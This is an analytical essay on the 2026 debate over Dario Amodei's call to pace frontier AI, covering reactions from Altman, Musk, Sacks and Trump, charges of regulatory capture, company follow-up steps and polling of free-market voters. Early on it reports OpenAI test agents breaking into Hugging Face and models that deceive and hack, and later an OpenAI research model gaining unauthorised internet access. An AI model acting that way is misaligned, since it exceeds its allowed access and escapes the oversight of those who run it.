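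In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents meant to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It did very little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

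He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
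3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the pause that Musk and others requested in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous agents was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he thought even an extra year or two would be very useful.

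Altman promised that OpenAI would accept the same kind of evaluators. Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, quotes him as saying pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. This was his third position on restraint, after he asked for licences in 2023 and called government approval "disastrous" in 2025.

Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." He did not promise to let evaluators into xAI, delay a model, support a law or back any change to antitrust rules. He may have meant that Amodei was right about the danger, or about all three steps. In *Dario Is Right*, an otherwise sympathetic newsletter article, Grech (2026) described the reply as three words that required nothing of Musk, and noted that neither he nor Altman had defended the idea in public after Donald Trump attacked it.

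### Restraint without rules

The argument that followed was less about whether companies should slow down than about whether government should have any part in it.

| Person | On companies slowing down | On the government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | In favour | Should require evaluators and make coordination legal |
| Altman | In favour, with the same evaluators as Anthropic | Less specific than in 2023, when he wanted licences |
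| Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing in his reply; against heavy regulation on 1 September |
| David Sacks | Free to do it if they want to | No antitrust waiver and no approval process |
| Trump | Against | None at first, then a voluntary agreement |

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto chief until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". But he wanted them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies, and he objected to any approval process that would replace that liability.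 He also questioned METR's independence.

A free-market reader can accept all of this without deciding whether AI is dangerous, which probably explains its appeal. But antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Sacks was recommending an agreement while refusing the waiver that would make it safe to sign. Each company could legally slow down alone, but it would lose customers to the others. The no-action letter that interested Dean Ball in June would be a narrower solution.

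The other weakness is the reliance on liability, which can discipline a company over ordinary harm. Amodei was worried about a catastrophe like the one in Ball's example, which no company could pay for. Sacks was still relying on the law, though. Constantin noted that Europe had also chosen liability, and that from 9 December it would treat standalone software as a product whose makers are liable even if they were not careless.

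### Trump's "sick conspiracy" and his accord

Trump was much more hostile. During a visit to Ireland he rejected pacing because it would help China, and he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. According to Grech, on 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His objection was not libertarian, since a libertarian wants rules that bind whoever is in office, and three months earlier his officials had put export controls on frontier models with hardly any notice.

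Two weeks later Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The agreement mentions future laws only vaguely, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

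This was a partial success for Amodei, because a president who had dismissed the concern as a conspiracy now wanted outsiders to inspect frontier companies, which is close to Amodei's first step. But nothing in the agreement slows anyone down, and Basu summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and seemed to regard the matter as settled.

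Musk and Altman's endorsements are unlikely to explain Trump's change, since he had rejected pacing after they endorsed it. The agreement came after a summer of security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face, and those incidents are a more likely explanation.

### How conservative commentators answered

Conservative commentators mostly sided with Sacks. On 14 September the conservative news site Townhall published *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), with a headline telling the companies that they did not need Washington's permission. The same day the Washington Free Beacon said Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". It mentioned in passing that his rivals had joined him, but did not treat this as a reason to take him more seriously.

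Mollie Hemingway, the editor of The Federalist, thought the alarm was about power. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes her saying that the companies wanted control after Trump leaves office, so that they could continue censorship and "keep anybody else out for decades to come". She shares economists' concern about barriers to entry, but adds a populist objection to censorship that would still apply even if the rules were proven to be good for competition.

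The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opened with Sacks's line about a cartel. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in a Michigan newspaper, recounted how American airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carrier (a major national airline) in 40 years. Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), a short item in The American Conservative, only reported the news, but that magazine has never strongly favored free markets.

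The libertarian magazine Reason had already voiced this suspicion in June, before the essay, in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), which named Anthropic and OpenAI below the headline. Critics on the left were just as suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for wanting no regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse.

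People who dislike regulation raise the self-interest objection, but so do Hanley, Rao and Noah, who want more of it. Like Sacks, they distrust executives who ask for legal favours. A speaker with better libertarian credentials than Amodei would probably have met the same distrust if he ran one of these companies.

### The case that they were serving themselves

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law, partly because it spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer for small start-ups but a weaker one for a company that grows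 large enough to threaten Anthropic, because the exemption ends at about that size.

The call for a slowdown gave critics a stronger argument, because a coordinated slowdown could save AI companies money. Suppose three companies each spend $40 billion a year on training and each has a third of the market. If all three halve their spending, each saves $20 billion and keeps its customers, who have to wait longer for better models. If only one does, it falls behind. Each company can therefore save this money and keep its customers only if the others agree to slow down too, and Amodei wanted the government to permit such an agreement. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a cartel member would describe the benefits the same way.

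Such an agreement would not last long if outsiders could ignore it. The best open-weight models come from China and are only months behind the leaders, so if American companies slowed down, customers could soon switch to something nearly as good and much cheaper. The companies would then need the government to restrain the outsiders too. Parts of Amodei's plan could do this. It would require evaluators at every frontier company, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while it talked to China about safety.

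Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would suit the company in front. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the share sale. According to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning is poor evidence either of candour or of hype about how powerful the product is.

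Musk had a more direct interest. He earns money from Anthropic, whose chief executive he was praising, because SpaceX sells it computing power. He might also benefit from a slowdown because xAI had been trying to catch up with the leading AI companies.

Some of these motives conflict. A customer that trains fewer models needs less computing power, so a real slowdown could reduce SpaceX's sales. Investors who value a company at $2 trillion expect fast growth, but Amodei was proposing to slow the improvement of its product. Anthropic benefits from a slowdown that freezes every company's position, whereas xAI benefits from one that lets followers catch up. The cartel argument is the strongest because it is the only one in which all three companies gain.

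### Whether "regulatory capture" is the right charge

Some free-market economists rejected the accusation, at least in its usual form. Alex Tabarrok argued in *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, on Marginal Revolution, that the standard model of capture does not fit. Tyler Cowen agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026). Their response is notable because both dislike most regulation and could have joined the attack on Amodei without hurting their reputations.

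They are right that "capture" is the wrong word. In the airline case, companies gained influence over an existing agency that was supposed to control them and used it to keep out competitors. In September 2026, no American agency licensed frontier AI, so there was no such agency to capture.

But this does not settle whether the proposal would protect incumbents. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, agreed that "capture" was the wrong word but thought the truth was no better. He argued that big business has no need to capture these regulations because it created them and already controls them. This is a fair correction to Tabarrok and Cowen, since a company that drafts a rule can write in its own advantages from the start.

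Whether it has done so depends on details. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier. As an invented example, suppose the leading company's models score 100 and a rival's score 90. If no company may gain more than five points a quarter and both gain the maximum, the leader will have 120 after a year and the rival 110, and the rival can't catch up. If the limit applies only to models that already score above 100, the rival can catch up within months. Amodei's principles are compatible with either law, though the first would suit Anthropic very well and the second would mostly hurt it.

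### Sincere, but rivals

Cowen thought the critics were too cynical about money, because Amodei, Altman and Musk already have plenty. He drew on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, which describes how strongly the three have competed. Each believes he cannot trust the others with very powerful AI and that the world would be best off if his own company won. So Cowen recommended believing executives who claim to act for the good of others, even though their selfish motives "also happen to align with their plans". He wrote that they worry sincerely about safety, but even more sincerely about not winning.

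This is a more plausible account of the three men than simple greed, and it explains some of what happened. An executive who distrusts his rivals has good reason to want independent evaluators inside their companies, and may accept evaluators in his own in exchange. Musk's reply fits this account less well, since he praised the plan without agreeing to evaluators at his own company.

Cowen's account also gives those who accept it a reason to stop calling Amodei a liar, but not much reason to support his law. An executive who sincerely thinks his own victory is best for humanity will sincerely support rules that help him win. Free-market readers can think a speaker honest and still discount what he says, as participants did in the 1978 pollution experiment. Cowen himself wanted all the companies, including Google and Meta, to finish roughly level in a highly competitive market, and he showed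 no enthusiasm for slowing them down.

He suggested watching what the companies spend on computing power, which he considered the real test. He saw the race to invest "continuing apace and even intensifying". Anthropic's later share filing supports his view. It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in November. This is awkward for a company that wants to slow down, although Amodei never asked for less computing power. Companies also use computing power to serve customers and study safety, so rising spending does not prove that the call was insincere.

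### Scott Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander gave the fullest reply a month later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which gave three reasons for thinking that every version of the conspiracy story was "clearly false".

He first argues that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI who isn't worried,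 runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The survey refutes the claim that companies invented the danger. It doesn't show that Amodei has the right remedy, because respondents weren't asked about his plan. Coxon agrees with Amodei about the danger, but he left because he thought Amodei's company was part of it.

Alexander's second argument is about dates. He found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. He then hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how it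 would help them raise money and win.

Amodei raised the alarm in 2013 and founded his company in 2021, which is strong evidence against a purely commercial motive. Alexander could strengthen this argument by adding that Amodei wanted competitors to cooperate nearly as early, several years before he had any competitors. But a long-held and sincere wish for cooperation does not make a particular rule neutral. Amodei now leads the front-runner, and he or his staff will have views about every threshold in the law.

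The same test gives a mixed result for Musk and Altman. Musk warned about AI in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote about the danger in early 2015, also before OpenAI existed, but he opposed approval rules ten years later.

Some free-market readers will think the 2013 document hurts Amodei more than it helps him. It shows him debating strategy with Yudkowsky, and many of these readers already regard the rationalists and effective altruists as a clique. The document is evidence that he isn't motivated by greed, but it also ties him to that group, so readers who think the group is mistaken will discount his views anyway. Alexander is poorly placed to reassure them because he belongs to the same community.

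His last argument is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Events since September support him. Amodei needed favours from a Republican government, and his essay led Trump to talk about a sick conspiracy. Basu described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". An executive who wanted a friendly regulator would probably have flattered Trump first. But people do sometimes make stupid plans, and companies can gain from a law passed by a later government, which is roughly what Hemingway suspects.

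### What the companies did next

If the self-interest objection is right, the companies would be expected to talk about slowing down without giving anything up. By early December, two of the three had made small concessions.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and followed a specific containment failure, so it looks more like a repair than the start of a slower pace. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks from 18 August. That pause began before Amodei's essay, so the call for a slowdown cannot have caused it.

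Altman also postponed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which weakens the theory that he was frightening people to sell shares. But the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. On the same day, OpenAI announced new products designed to act more independently.

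On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in what they said. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each advance. Brockman's views had apparently shifted since 2017. Such an agreement would again need either the antitrust waiver that Sacks refused or a great deal of trust between the companies.

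Anthropic had meanwhile started working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. Amodei cited bank examiners as the precedent, but Karpf doubts that the evaluators can do much, because bank examiners are backed by the government's power to punish. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot fine anyone. Ball's chartered inspectors would come closer to bank supervision.

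Amodei announced the most expensive step on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pause because no incident forced it, and because a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, does not normally hold back its next product.

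The training delay may not have improved safety much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so it could presumably make up much of the lost time later. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, but it suggests that one company acting alone can make a real sacrifice for very little delay. This supports Amodei's argument that pacing needs coordination and weakens Sacks's argument that the companies can simply go ahead and do it.

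Musk's companies did the least. xAI signed the White House agreement, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk among the executives who met Trump that day. xAI has therefore formally accepted the idea of outside evaluators. But the agreement carries no penalties, and xAI does not appear to have paused any training, delayed a model or given evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Musk had endorsed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed costs on his own company, but his companies do not seem to have changed anything as a result of the essay he endorsed in 2026.

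## Whether free-market audiences moved

Polls from autumn 2026 show little sign that Amodei, Altman and Musk changed free-market voters' minds about AI. Before September, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and Republicans were no more likely to think so afterwards. About a quarter of voters wanted to leave AI to the free market in both March and September.

### Voters who would leave AI to the market

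Rasmussen Reports, a polling company, asks likely voters whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. That question comes closer to measuring a free-market outlook than a question about party does, and Rasmussen asked it before and after the call for a slowdown. The March figures come from *Regulate Artificial Intelligence, Most Voters Say* and the September figures from *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

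| Answer | March 2026 | 16–17 and 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government needs to regulate AI | 61% | 64% |
| Let the free market decide | 25% | 26% |
| Not sure | 13% | 10% |

Support for regulation rose by 3 points, apparently because undecided voters made up their minds. If the endorsements had persuaded many free-market voters, the figure in the second row should have fallen.

A small effect is still possible. The September poll had 1,074 respondents. If the March sample was about the same size, the change in the free-market share has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the true share could have fallen by almost 3 points. In that case, the endorsements and everything else that happened between the two polls would have won over, on balance, about one in nine of the people who wanted the market to decide.

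The question may also miss the kind of change that matters most here, because it allows only two answers. Dean Ball wants markets to decide nearly everything about AI except how to prevent a catastrophe, and a voter who had adopted a similar view might still answer "free market". The September interviews also began only four days after Amodei's essay, which left very little time for its argument to spread.

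### Republicans and the pace of AI

Polls about the speed of AI development come closer to what Amodei asked for. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, about two weeks after his essay. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The panel is a random sample of households rather than volunteers, which makes this one of the better polls of the season.

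YouGov had found almost the same total in late July. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an older figure from a Fox News poll in January.

| Thought AI was moving too fast | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | – | – | – |
| YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | 63% | 68% | 65% | 56% |
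| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |

The Republican figure fell by 2 points, too little to mean anything. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters asked different questions. About 11% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds, while almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose one. That should have pushed the AP-NORC figures up slightly, so the lack of a rise among Republicans is more notable.

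Public support for slowing AI is also much older than Amodei's September call. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group that favours regulation, lists a poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that Americans still wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people.

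There are some signs of movement. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the results of an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. But Republicans were still the least worried group, with 29% calling AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats.

Another poll found opinion moving the other way. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans liked AI more than Americans overall did. It is odd that AI became more popular just after the people who build it had called it dangerous, though somebody can like AI and still want rules for it.

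### The unsigned survey of likely voters

*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results, describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The survey asked what they prioritise most on AI. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%, independents by 77% to 10% and Democrats by 80% to 10%.

The sheet names neither a pollster nor a sponsor. Its description of the sample closely resembles the one in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll for a group that campaigns for AI rules. But it also resembles the one in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), so the wording isn't enough to identify who paid for the survey. The survey deserves less weight than the others until someone acknowledges running or sponsoring it.

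Its question also favors supporters of regulation, because "safety" could mean a law, a company's own testing or just a product that works properly. Free-market economists want safety too, so James Broughel could have answered "safety" in 2023 and still opposed every licensing proposal in Congress.

Among Republicans, 77% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. More of them thought he put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%). They themselves tended to prefer safety first, but the difference didn't seem to bother them much. They seem not to have thought about AI policy for long. If the experiments on Republican speeches about democracy are a good guide, such voters should be easier to persuade than those with settled opinions.

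### What else happened that summer and autumn

Even a clear shift among Republicans would have had several possible causes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR published its account in August. Some respondents to YouGov's July poll may already have heard about the attack, so the poll is an imperfect baseline. AI was also improving quickly, and people may have noticed that for themselves.

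Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, reports that Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" on 14 September, two days after Amodei published them. Republicans who followed the news therefore heard their president contradict three technology executives. If the executives shifted Republican opinion by 5 points and Trump shifted it back by 5, the polls would show no change.

The causes should affect opinion differently, though. A hacking attack should worry both parties. An endorsement that worked as campaigners hope would mainly persuade people who dislike regulation. A verbal attack by Trump should reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats, much as his vaccine endorsement divided the parties in 2020. Between July and September, the gap between the parties on the pace of AI grew from 12 to 22 points, almost entirely because more Democrats were worried. This most closely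 matches the pattern expected from Trump's attack, though some of the increase may come from comparing two pollsters.

Trump does not seem to have persuaded the wider public. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. But his ratings on AI were already falling before his "hoax" remark. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published the day he made it, 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March.

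His main argument against a slowdown, that it would help China, had not persuaded most voters in the spring either. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter regulation even when warned that America might lose its lead.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could provide a cleaner test. It asked a random sample of about 1,300 adults its core questions about AI early in 2026 and again in June and July. A third round with the same wording would at least avoid the problem of comparing different polls.

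### Why party is a poor stand-in for libertarian views

Most of these figures are by party because pollsters routinely report that breakdown, but Republicans and libertarians differ greatly on AI.

The first round of Annenberg's survey asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. Only 8% said too much, and that group was not mainly Republican (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

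| Government regulation of AI so far | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| About the right amount | 14% | 18% | 39% |
| Too much | 9% | 10% | 7% |

Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI was already over-regulated. The middle row complicates this comparison somewhat, because the federal government had passed few rules for AI by then, and someone who called that "about right" may well have preferred a light touch. Still, more than half of Republicans wanted the government to do more, six months before Amodei's essay. They were not a free-market audience in the relevant sense, since they already wanted more regulation and didn't need an unlikely messenger to persuade them.

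Republicans also have reasons for restricting AI that a libertarian would reject. In the UMass poll, they opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even among Trump's strongest supporters, 42% were against and 25% in favour. Respondents who objected mentioned land use, natural resources, utility bills and distrust of the industry. A libertarian would normally defend a company's right to build on land it owns.

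Party loyalty also affects how people judge the government. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that two-thirds of Americans had such doubts in May 2026. Democrats and independents were sceptical, while Republicans were divided. With their own party in the White House, many Republicans seem to have trusted the government more than a libertarian should, since a libertarian has reason to doubt that officials will regulate AI well whoever is president.

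The size of the party gap also depends heavily on the question. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported almost no gap, with 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considering AI at least somewhat risky for society. In the Economist/YouGov poll, the share who thought the risks were very serious was 24 points higher among Democrats. Republicans evidently see a danger but are less alarmed by it, so a campaign group and its opponents can each cite a poll that supports them.

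Poll results broken down by party can fail to show the effect of even a successful endorsement. If a fifth of Republicans dislike technology regulation on principle and an endorsement converted a quarter of them, which would be remarkable, the share of all Republicans who want regulation would rise by only 5 points. That is about the margin of error for Republicans in the AP-NORC poll if they made up a third of the sample, so the poll could easily miss the change. The Republican figure would also exclude converts who call themselves independents.

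Pollsters could get a much better measure of whether free-market audiences moved by using questions they already ask. The Economist/YouGov survey of 1,401 registered voters includes one that YouGov (2026) labels "Message to Government: Help or Leave Me Alone". Pollsters could compare how the "leave me alone" voters answer questions about AI over several months. LessWrong's surveys identify libertarians directly, but the rationalists who answer them were already worried about AI.

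### Whom voters trust on AI

Polls about trust are more discouraging for a famous endorser. In the August 2023 survey that Public Citizen lists, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. A new group founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had helped to defeat in a race for Congress, commissioned that poll, so the questions may have favoured the answer he wanted.

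Voters can distrust AI executives to regulate themselves and still believe their warnings. A voter who thinks Altman would cut corners may for that reason believe him when he says his product needs outside inspection. Such a voter would find a law more convincing than David Sacks's advice that the companies slow down on their own. The distrust therefore weakens support for voluntary promises more than it weakens support for binding rules.

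The government is not much more popular. RealClearPolling reports that 36% of voters in Fox News polling in early 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39% in 2023. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten voters in a May poll called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. Many Americans apparently want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to do the job badly. A free-market speaker might appeal to them by proposing rules that require less trust in officials, such as Ball's private inspectors or Vitalik Buterin's liability.

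Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. The AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from a week earlier. Polls taken within two weeks of each other disagree about which party leads, so most voters probably haven't linked AI to a party yet.

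Voters also rank AI low among their concerns. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI also came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group. So persuading voters that AI could kill everyone may not be enough to change how they vote, and a Republican legislator who opposes AI rules risks little by ignoring them.

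None of the questions quoted here identifies who is making the argument, so the answers cannot show whether a libertarian would persuade more people than a scientist or a campaigner. An experiment could, but it would need a large sample. To reliably detect a 5-point difference between two messengers, researchers would need about 1,570 free-market voters in each group. If such voters are 26% of the electorate, as in Rasmussen's September poll, that would require a general sample of about 12,000 people, four times as many as in the largest of these polls. If the researchers wanted only committed libertarians, and those were 10% of voters, they would need more than 31,000 people. The largest of the vaccine studies recruited far more than that, so a sample of this size is feasible.

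### What the free-market organisations said

Think tanks are a small but attentive audience, and they explain their reasons in writing. Broughel had heard the unlikely advocates by 2023. His paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute opens with warnings about superintelligence from Musk and Steve Wozniak, then covers Altman's support for oversight of the most powerful systems.

Broughel treated technologists such as Musk as a reason for more caution about regulation. He welcomed their "fresh perspective" but thought their inexperience in public policy could lead to hasty rules. He called this way of making rules "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase he borrowed from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. This objection differs from the one about self-interest and is harder for a technologist to answer. Broughel could accept that Musk was sincere and understood computers,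 and still think he knew nothing about how regulation works in practice. The criticism applies much less to Ball, who has spent his career on policy.

Broughel thought regulation would be necessary where existing law was inadequate and markets had failed badly, and he expected long-term existential risks to need "potentially more aggressive solutions" than everyday ones. Ball's example, a cyberattack that does more damage than any company could pay for, is that kind of market failure.

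Broughel also praised AI companies for regulating themselves. He thought firms often had powerful incentives to fix problems that threatened their money or reputation, and that this "regulation by markets" worked faster than official regulation. By that standard, free-market organisations could praise the voluntary agreement that Trump and the companies signed in September 2026 without changing their minds, so their praise would not be evidence that Musk or Amodei had persuaded anyone. Support for a binding rule like Amodei's compulsory evaluators would be much better evidence.

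Other free-market organisations seem to have kept their earlier views in what they published in 2026. In June, Adam Thierer of R Street urged the country to reject government control of AI, and Reason called new AI rules self-serving. Both pieces appeared three months before the September call, so they can only show that earlier endorsements, including Musk's in 2024 and Ball's in May, had not persuaded these writers.

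The closest thing to a shift was at the Cato Institute. Its head, Peter Goettler, had made the institute's usual case against AI rules, while Londono's 2026 article allowed for some guardrails on companies. But they are two writers with different subjects, and Londono was mainly worried about the government.
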